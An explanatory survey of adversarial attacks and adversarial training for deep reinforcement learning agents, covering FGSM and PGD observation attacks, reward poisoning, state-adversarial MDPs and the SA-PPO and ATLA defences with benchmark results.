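# Adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning, and how gradient-based and training-time attacks undermine it

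## What is adversarial training for a reinforcement learning agent, and which gradients can an attacker use?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ, and it is well documented that a tiny, carefully chosen change to its input can turn a good output into a bad one. In adversarial training, the developer exposes the agent to simulated attacks while it is still learning, in the hope that it will withstand real ones later. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the most widely studied defences for agents.

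A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to one quantity most changes another. An attacker can use a gradient to falsify a trained agent's observations, and a defender can use the same gradient to generate attacks for the agent to practise against. An attacker with access to the training process can use a different gradient, which measures how corrupted data will change what the agent learns.

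### How an agent learns

At every time step the environment is in some state s. The agent receives an observation x of that state, takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r, while the environment moves to a new state. The observation can differ from the state, as when a car's GPS receiver reports the wrong position. The policy π is the rule that turns observations into actions, and π(a|x) is the probability that the agent picks action a when it observes x. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

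Most methods also learn to predict the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and then following the policy. A learned estimate of either is called a value function, or critic.

Learners fall into two broad families. One learns action values and reads the policy off them. Its standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained to play Atari video games from raw pixels. The network outputs one Q-value for each legal action, and apart from occasional random moves the agent takes the action with the highest. It stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, which in those experiments held the latest million frames. After each move it draws a small random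 batch of old transitions and adjusts θ to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The target contains the network's own estimate of the next state, so an error in one place can spread to others.

Policy-gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy directly. They average ∇θ log π(a|s) · A over recent experience and move θ in that direction. The advantage, A, estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted, so the update makes an action more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the most common version in this literature. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and makes several passes over it before collecting another. To keep any one batch from changing the policy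 too much, it removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, typically with ε = 0.2. This ε is unrelated to the ε used below for the size of an attack. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), value-based learners generally do best with a short list of actions, while policy-based learners suit continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

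In either family, the agent helps create its own training data. For example, Mnih and colleagues note that if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the preference then switches to the right, the data will switch too. They warned that this could create feedback loops in which the learner gets stuck or diverges. A replay memory reduces the effect by averaging over older behaviour.

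### Adversarial examples

The attacks come from image classification. An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed these errors to the largely linear behavior of neural networks. For a linear function w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight moves the output by ε·m·n. Small shifts can therefore add up to a large change when there are many inputs. The Atari agents discussed below take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so n = 28,224.

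For a network that is only roughly linear, the attacker replaces the weights with the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), which describes how the loss J (the measure of the network's error on input x with correct answer y) responds to each input. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any input. FGSM costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient at each new point, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget:

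xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection onto the set of inputs within ε of the original. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε. The extra steps pay off when the loss surface curves, because the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one further along.

A small example shows how FGSM works on an agent. Suppose the observation consists of two numbers, x = (1.0, 0.5), and the agent can go left or right, with

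Q(left) = x₁ and Q(right) = 0.4·x₁ + x₂.

Left is worth 1.0 and right 0.9, so the agent goes left. The attacker needs a loss to increase, and the chosen action can't serve as one because almost every tiny change to the input leaves it the same, making its gradient zero. Attackers usually turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiating each and dividing by the total) and use the negative logarithm of the preferred action's probability as the loss. This loss grows with Q(right) − Q(left) = −0.6·x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is negative in x₁ and positive in x₂, so with ε = 0.1 FGSM lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. The agent now receives (0.9, 0.6), which makes left worth 0.90 and right worth 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96, so it goes right.

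FGSM moved the gap between the actions by 0.16 when 0.1 was enough, so any budget above 0.0625 would have worked. PGD would find the same perturbation, because these Q-functions are linear. Random noise is far weaker. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 on each number flips the decision in only 7.5 per cent of draws. With thousands of inputs, random shifts mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an image classifier trained with random noise still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of FGSM examples, about as many as one trained without noise.

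### Attacks on finished policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that FGSM works against agents as well as classifiers. They trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN and two algorithms that learn the policy directly, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting parameters, kept at most the best three, and measured the average score over ten runs under attack. The attack changed the pixels the policy received but not its parameters, so it is a test-time attack.

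With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, but no algorithm produced a resistant policy. A change of 0.001 disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, so an attacker making changes this small must write directly to the network's numerical input rather than alter the picture on a screen. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot did even more damage for the same total change. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

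All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the policy's parameters and can compute its gradients. Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attackers, who did not know the parameters but could train their own policy on the same game, use it to compute perturbations, and feed those to the target. Some of these attackers knew the target's training algorithm and network design but not its random initialization, and others did not know the algorithm either. The attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less, but perturbations that transferred between algorithms still lowered scores substantially in most games, especially at larger budgets. Keeping the parameters secret therefore offers limited protection when an attacker can train a policy on the same task. Huang and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggested adversarial training as one to try in future work.

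### Training against the worst case

For classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every δ inside the budget.

The inner maximisation is the attack. For each image, it finds the perturbation δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on those images. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so PGD is used to approximate it, and the guarantee depends on PGD finding something close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got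 very similar losses every time. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks will not do much better, but there could still be a rare, worse input that gradients do not lead to. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best classifiers kept more than 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

For an agent the developer wants the highest return under the most harmful attacker:

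max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where the agent acts on ν(s) in place of s.

Here ν is the attacker's rule for replacing each true observation with a false one within the budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this notation and calls the resulting problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker changes only what the agent sees, such as a car's GPS reading, and not the car's actual position.

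The two formulas look alike, but an agent's mistake changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next image. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation matters only if it changes the action. Once it does, the agent enters a state it would not otherwise have visited. The attacker therefore minimises over whole sequences of perturbations, and the most damaging perturbation now may be one that leads to disaster twenty steps later. FGSM and PGD, applied to one observation at a time, do not account for later steps unless their loss includes information about the future. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that, because the effects compound, training attacks of one fixed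 strength tend to be either too destructive for the agent to learn from or too mild to teach it anything.

One way to address the planning problem is to train the attacker itself by reinforcement learning, with the agent's loss as its reward. This learned adversary can plan over many steps and needs only black-box access to the agent, but it requires a second training run, which often takes a lot of compute.

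### The defender's practice attacks

A developer who trains a classifier has the correct label for each image, and an attack pushes the network away from that label. Agents have no such labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the action a trained policy ranked highest was the right one. During training, a defender can often do better than this, because many agents are already learning a value function that estimates how bad each wrong action would be.

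Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) built their practice attacks this way in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. They define an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. With two actions, as in the example above, pushing the agent off the best action also pushes it onto the worst, but with six actions it may not. For DQN-type agents, the method computes the gradient of a loss that falls as the worst action becomes more probable, then tries several random step lengths along that direction. It checks which action the agent would take for each resulting observation and what that action is worth in the true state, then keeps the most harmful observation.

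Training starts with an agent that has already learned the task normally. At each step, the attack replaces the observation, the agent acts on the false one, the environment responds from its true state, and the learner updates its parameters as usual. Pattanaik and colleagues then tested the agents under altered physical conditions, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, and found that they coped better than ordinary agents. That experiment measured resistance to a changed environment, not to falsified observations.

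For continuous actions, the attack follows the critic's gradient, changing the observation x step by step to lower Q(s, π(x)). The original version mistakenly used the false observation x in place of the true state s as well. Zhang and colleagues corrected this, because the action takes effect in the true state. They also note that if the critic is badly trained or its gradients are uninformative, the attack changes the observation in a useless direction, and the agent trains against attacks that are too weak. PPO has a further problem because its critic usually learns only V. Lowering V(x) finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, but that observation may well not provoke a bad action.

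Developers also differ in where they insert the training attacks and which network they compute them against. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 method periodically adds perturbed states to a DQN's replay memory, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains teams of agents to find paths without colliding. It replaces a fraction of the observations in each PPO batch with FGSM or PGD versions computed against a frozen copy of an earlier policy. A frozen copy keeps training stable, but Schott and colleagues warn in their survey that the agent may learn to beat that one attacker while the perturbations become less effective against its updated policy. The alternative is to recompute the attack against the current policy as it changes.

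### A real attacker inside the training loop

In all these schemes, the attacker is part of the defender's own software. The defender limits the size and frequency of its attacks and can switch it off. A real attacker with access to the training process is outside the defender's control and wants the agent to learn the wrong thing. Interfering with the observations, actions or rewards from which the agent learns is called a training-time attack, or poisoning. It can resemble adversarial training, since both can feed the agent false observations, but a poisoner may also alter the rewards, which the defender's own attacks leave unchanged.

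A poisoner can also make use of a gradient that has no role in FGSM or PGD. Wu and colleagues give the standard training step as θ′ = θ − η·∇θL(θ, z), where z is the batch of training data and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. The new parameters depend on z, so the attacker can ask how they would change if z changed:

∂θ′/∂z = −η · ∂/∂z [ ∇θL(θ, z) ].

An attacker can use the input gradient to change the agent's current action while the parameters θ stay fixed, and the update gradient to change θ itself. Computing the update gradient exactly requires white-box knowledge of the learner at the current point in training. This is more than an attacker needs against a finished policy, because the parameters keep changing during training.

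The two-number example shows the difference. Write Q(left) as w·x with weights w = (1, 0), and let the learning rate η be 0.1. The agent sees the true observation (1.0, 0.5) and goes left. Suppose the true target is 1.0, which equals the network's prediction, so the weights would not change without an attack. For a squared-error loss with a factor of one half, the gradient of the update with respect to the reward is η·x = (0.1, 0.05), so each unit of false reward moves the two weights by those amounts. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the reward, the weights become (0.9, −0.05) and Q(left) at this observation drops to 0.875, while Q(right) is still 0.9. The agent now goes right on a clean observation, with no attacker present. Any reduction in the reward above 0.8 would have had the same result.

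Training against FGSM attacks would not have exposed this falsification, because the observation was genuine and only the reward was false. The damage can also continue beyond one update. An agent that has switched to going right will gather its next experience mostly on the right, so it will see less of the uncorrupted evidence that left was better. Poisoning algorithms exploit such effects by choosing corruptions that steer the learner over many updates.

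## Why does the method borrowed from image classifiers often fail for agents?

Developers first tried to make agents robust with the method that had worked for image classifiers, which was to train them on attacked inputs. In early experiments, agents learned to resist the attack used in training. In later, harsher tests, agents trained this way were often no better protected than ordinary ones, and some never learned the task. This is partly because the attacks used in training were weak. The problem is also harder than classification, because an attack on observations can leave an agent with no policy that is best in every situation.

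### The first recipe

The method is the training loop that Pattanaik and colleagues used. The developer usually takes a trained agent, attacks its observations in some or all time steps, and lets it keep learning. The input gradient for the attack can come from the agent's Q-values, action probabilities or critic. The learner stores each false observation ŝ with the action, reward and next observation, like any other experience.

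Without labels, the agent can learn only from its rewards, and an attack can make these misleading. If the attacker makes one state look like another, the agent records the outcome of its action in the first state as if it had happened in the second, where the same action may have quite different consequences. A network that receives only the current observation can at best average the two outcomes. In a DQN, a false next observation also distorts the training target.

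Early results looked encouraging. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an A3C agent to play Pong from 42 × 42 greyscale frames until it scored optimally. They then retrained it with either uniform random noise (up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel) or an FGSM perturbation (ε = 0.001 or 0.005) added to every frame, froze it, and attacked it with FGSM at budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. After enough retraining with either disturbance, the agent withstood some levels of FGSM, including perturbations much larger than those it had trained on. Retraining on FGSM seemed to work better than retraining on noise.

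Kos and Song called these results preliminary. They had tested one game and one kind of attack, and they warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. They also altered a single frame by varying amounts, both in the direction of the attack and in a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped which action the agent would choose at each point. The map was a patchwork of different actions before retraining and looked even more fragmented afterwards. One frame is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agent had learned to cope with particular perturbations without becoming less sensitive to small changes in general.

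The same experiments showed that the timing of an attack matters. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, did not work particularly well. Kos and Song did far more damage with about 120 frames per episode by attacking only when the agent's value function was above a threshold, which happened when the agent was close to scoring. Classifier robustness is usually measured as an average over images, which would not show the difference between those two attacks.

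Pattanaik and colleagues trained their agents against stronger attacks but tested them mainly under changed physics, so it remained unclear how well the agents would handle falsified observations.

### The worst case for a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state s, the set B(s) contains the observations the attacker may show the agent, such as all those within ε of the true one. The attacker picks ν(s) from B(s), the agent draws its action a from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment moves from the true state s to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a).

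If the policy π is fixed, its value under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

For each observation ŝ that the attacker could show, the sums give the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches next. The attacker chooses the ŝ that makes this total smallest. Since V(s′) on the right-hand side is also a value under attack, this choice takes all the attacker's future opportunities into account. In a small problem, the equation is easy to solve by starting with a value of zero everywhere and applying it repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

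Zhang and colleagues proved that a strongest attacker against a fixed agent always exists, because finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which has a best policy that involves no randomness. An agent under attack is not guaranteed to have such a policy.

### When no policy is best everywhere

They showed this with an example of three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving S₁, 1 for each step it stays in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without an attacker is to leave S₁ and stay in S₂ or S₃, which has a discounted return of 100 from any starting state.

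If the attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other, the value drops from 100 to 0. The attacker shows S₂ when the agent is in S₁, so the agent stays and earns nothing. It shows S₁ when the agent is in S₂ or S₃, so the agent leaves and earns nothing. The table gives the value of several policies under the strongest attacker. The last two rows are not in the original example but follow from the same equation.

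| Policy | Starting in S₁ | Starting in S₂ | Starting in S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |

The attacker cannot affect the policies below the first row, because they ignore the observation. Of the eight deterministic policies, six treat some states differently from others, and the attacker can hold each of those to zero. The other two are "always stay" and "always move", and neither does as well as a coin toss from all three starting states. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here randomness helps.

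The example also has no best policy among those that consider only the current observation. A best policy would have to be worth 100 from S₂, since "always stay" achieves that. To match it, the policy would have to stay with certainty whatever it saw, because the attacker can show it anything. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S₁, where other policies earn 50 or more. In the last rows of the table, as the probability of staying rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the value from S₂ goes up and the value from S₁ goes down.

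Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same three-state example to prove that memory does not remove the difficulty. Even when policies can use the whole history of observations and actions, there is not always one that is best from every starting state. If an attacker shows the same observation at every step, an agent that does not see its rewards while acting cannot tell from its history where it started.

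Later work has found two conditions under which a best policy does exist. One is a fixed probability distribution over starting states. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem with such a distribution, if policies can use memory and randomness, at least one achieves the highest possible worst-case return. If the agent in the example always starts in S₂, that policy is to stay. Most training environments have a fixed starting distribution, so the lack of a best policy cannot by itself explain why deep agents fail. But these agents may be unable to represent the policy they need. A standard DQN agent remembers at most a few frames and, once trained, picks its actions almost deterministically.

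The other condition is that the attacker can show a false state only if it has the same optimal action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack, because no false observation can change its action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) both adopt this restriction. The three-state example violates it because the right action in S₁ is wrong in S₂.

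Li and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare enough in complex tasks to neglect, and they support this with experiments using FGSM and PGD. This is plausible for Atari games, because an invisible change to the pixels hardly ever changes which move is best. It is less convincing for robots, because the proof assumes a finite list of actions. The best force to apply to a joint usually varies continuously with the robot's position, so almost any false reading would change it a little.

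### Fragile networks and fragile policies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, distinguish two sources of weakness in an agent. Its neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, as a classifier's may, and its policy can be fragile even when the agent reads every observation perfectly.

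They demonstrated the second weakness in a small gridworld, where an agent moves from cell to cell. Reaching the target adds 1 to its reward and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap subtracts 1. The agent chooses actions from an exact table of the best action in every cell, not with a neural network, and it walks to the target when there is no attacker. The attacker may show the agent one of the four neighbouring cells instead of its actual cell. This makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly, so its total reward falls without limit. The agent takes the best action for the cell it is shown, so the failure does not come from a neural network's errors and could not be fixed by improving one.

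Memory can help because an agent facing a fixed attacker has a partially observable problem, in which the same observation can come from different states and earlier observations help to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward in the gridworld. But that policy was a response to one known attacker, and a new attacker that knew about the memory could adapt to it.

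The analysis by Li and colleagues helps explain the other weakness, the fragile network. They show that ordinary training reduces a Q-network's average error, while robustness requires the largest error over all inputs to be small. A network can be accurate on nearly all inputs from normal play and still be badly wrong on a few unusual inputs nearby. Normal play seldom reaches those inputs, but an attacker looks for them by following the gradient. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably the main weakness of Atari agents.

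The method borrowed from image classifiers doesn't directly address either weakness. It adds some bad inputs to the training data, but it doesn't limit how sharply the network's output can change between those inputs or give the agent a memory with which to notice a false observation.

### Results under strong attacks

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on PPO agents controlling simulated robots, attacking the agents in half or all of their training steps. They measured each agent's average score over 50 episodes without an attack and under five different attacks. The agents attacked during training hardly learned to move. In Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, an ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest attack. An agent attacked in half of its training steps scored 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest, and one attacked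 in every step scored 6 and 4.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test more carefully. They trained 21 agents for each method, reported the one with median robustness, and attacked it with hundreds of adversaries, including some trained by reinforcement learning. This time the agents learned their tasks. The table shows both tests. The 2020 results are for the agents attacked in half of their training steps.

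| Test | Task | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, strongest attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 |
| 2020 | Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| 2020 | Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 |
| 2021 | Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| 2021 | Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
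| 2021 | Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |
| 2021 | HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |

Hopper and Walker2d appear in both tests with the same perturbation budgets, so the method does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in 2020. The later results were still poor. On Hopper and Walker2d, adversarially trained agents did worse under the strongest attack than agents trained without it. On Ant and HalfCheetah, adversarial training helped, but it reduced the normal score by more than a quarter.

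The 2020 tests covered two other learning algorithms. One was DDPG, which learns a Q-function together with a deterministic policy for continuous actions. DDPG agents attacked in half of their training steps kept most of their normal score on all five tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried, a better result than PPO's. Under the strongest attack, however, they did worse than ordinary agents on three tasks and only slightly better on the other two. On Hopper, the worst-case score fell from 606 to 41. These figures come from the median agent of 11 training runs, so one unlucky run probably doesn't explain them.

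The DQN agents trained on four Atari games, with attacks on half of the frames. Zhang and colleagues then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the adversarially trained agent averaged 10 without an attack and −21 under attack. An ordinary agent scored 21 without an attack and −21 under attack, so adversarial training lowered the normal score and gave no protection. In Freeway, both agents scored zero under attack. Agents trained with a smoothness penalty scored a perfect 21 in Pong under the same attack, so robust play was possible in that game.

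This result does not necessarily contradict Kos and Song's success in the same game, because the experiments used different agents and attacks. Kos and Song retrained an already trained A3C agent and tested it with FGSM, while the later test used a DQN agent and ten steps of PGD. An agent can learn to resist a one-step attack like FGSM and still fail against one like PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step.

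### Why attacks built on the training critic are weak

PPO's critic is a poor guide for an attacker because it estimates the value of observations, not actions. In the 2020 tests, the critic attack lowered an ordinary PPO agent's average score on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,589. Random noise within the same budget lowered it to 4,480, and the strongest attack lowered it to 914. On Humanoid, the agent scored slightly higher under the critic attack than without it.

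Having a critic that values actions does not solve the problem. On a task where the agent balances a pendulum, the attack based on DDPG's own Q-function left the score at its maximum of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues then froze the policy and trained a new Q-function purely for the attack, with the loss

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]².

The first sum makes Q predict the returns of the frozen policy. The second penalises Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the new Q-function helped the attacker no more than the old one, and the agent's score stayed at 1,000. Adding the penalty reduced the score to 92. Q is a neural network too, so its gradient can lead towards an action that looks bad only because of an error in the network. The penalty smooths out many of these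 errors and usually made the attack stronger, although on Humanoid an ordinary PPO agent scored lower when the attacker left the penalty out.

Even a perfectly accurate critic of the usual kind would underestimate the damage from an attack. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then following the policy on correct observations, but a real attacker will falsify the later observations too. In the three-state example, the right action in any state is worth 100 and the wrong one 99, because the agent can resume collecting rewards on the next step. The critic's values therefore imply that a successful attack lowers the return by 1, when an attack repeated at every step lowers it by all 100.

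The weakness of the attack partly explains why the agents in the 2021 test gained so little protection, but not why the PPO agents of 2020 failed to learn. Perturbations that barely affected a trained agent must have disrupted one that was still learning.

The 2021 Hopper agent learned to resist the critic attack it was trained against. Under that attack it scored 2,681, close to its normal 2,755, while an ordinary agent fell to 1,464. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked the same agent with a learned adversary, its score dropped to 291.

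## Which training methods give agents more protection, and how much?

In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests on Hopper, the best agent scored 1,772 under the strongest attack, compared with 636 for an ordinary agent. Its score was nearly three times as high, but only about half of what it earned without an attack. It had trained against an attacker that was also learning, with a penalty for sudden changes of action. Later methods are designed to give similar protection with less computation. Some calculate the worst case instead of searching for it, and one adjusts the strength of each attack to the agent's situation.

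### Penalising sudden changes of action

The penalty comes from a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. Let V(s) be a policy's value without an attack and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest attacker. Then

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ C · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

where C = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · Rmax and Rmax is the largest reward, positive or negative, for a single step. D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference in the probability that the policy gives to any set of actions when it sees ŝ instead of s. If false observations barely change what the agent does, they can't cost it much.

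The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802, while the return can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. It also covers only the return a policy loses to an attack. An agent that ignores its observations, like "always stay" in the three-state example, loses nothing but may earn little even without an attack. The bound is more useful as a guide to what a developer should penalise.

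The PPO version, SA-PPO, suits robots whose policy network outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution over actions, with the same standard deviation σ in every state. It adds this term to the PPO loss, multiplied by a weight κ:

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ ‖².

The sum covers the states in the current batch. The agent acts on true observations throughout training, and the false ones are used only to compute the penalty, so they don't corrupt its experience the way they did in the method borrowed from classifiers.

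Ordinary gradient ascent can't find the worst ŝ if it starts at ŝ = s, because the distance and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to each gradient step. The other, convex relaxation, computes limits that enclose every output the network could produce within the budget, so that training shrinks an upper bound on the penalty.

For a DQN, the penalty concerns only the preferred action a*. In each state it equals

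max( max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c ),

where c is a small margin. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between left and right, the worst perturbation put right ahead by 0.06, so the penalty would be 0.06. Training would lower it until left led by c for every observation within the budget.

On Humanoid, the penalty raised the score under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074, and the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. On HalfCheetah, in the 2021 tests, the penalised agent scored 3,028 under attack, compared with −660 for an ordinary agent, but only 3,632 without an attack, compared with 7,117. Increasing the penalty's weight, κ, also has limits. On Hopper, the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried cut the normal score to 1,436, and none of the weights they tried gave as much protection as training with a learned adversary.

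### Training against a learned adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained an agent in a game against an adversary that applied forces to the agent's body. According to Zhang and colleagues, the goal was to prepare agents for changes in mass, length or friction, not for false observations. Unlike an agent that receives false observations, an agent that gets pushed can still see where it is, so it needs only the current observation to act well against a fixed adversary.

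Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the adversary change the observations instead. The agent and the adversary are separate neural networks, and both learn with PPO:

1. With the adversary fixed, the agent acts on the false observations ŝ. PPO then updates the agent from its record of false observations, actions and rewards.
2. With the agent fixed, the adversary sees each true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the budget and shows the result to the agent. When the agent earns r, the adversary earns −r, and PPO updates the adversary.
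3. The two steps repeat, with one update each per round.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the agent's policy and advantage estimates on the true states, but this gave worse results.

Some of the agents had memory from an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next. Training covered sequences of up to 100 steps.

When used to test trained agents, the learned adversary exposed a failure that gradient attacks had missed. The strongest earlier attack, which used a separately trained Q-function, made Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving and left them with a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. Ant scored 268 under the earlier attack and −872 under the learned adversary, and HalfCheetah scored 489 and −660. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of wrong actions, and a single step in that series may look no worse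 than standing still, so attacks that judged one action at a time did not find it. The difference was smaller on Hopper, which scored 794 and 636, probably because a fall ends the episode and an attack can't reduce the reward much further.

The table gives the ATLA results. Each cell lists the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six kinds of attack.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
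|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
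| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, since training without false observations doesn't reward an agent for detecting them. ATLA without memory did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. With memory, ATLA did better than SA-PPO on those two tasks but still much worse on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers. Zhang and colleagues think a smoother network matters more when observations are that large.

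The combination had the best worst-case score on every task, though on Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing to ATLA with memory. The combination's advantage fits the distinction between fragile networks and fragile policies, because the penalty addresses the network and the adversary mainly the policy. Under the strongest attack, the combined agents scored 56 to 72 per cent of what an ordinary agent scores when it isn't attacked. Without an attack, they scored 6 to 14 per cent below the ordinary agent on three tasks and slightly above it on Hopper.

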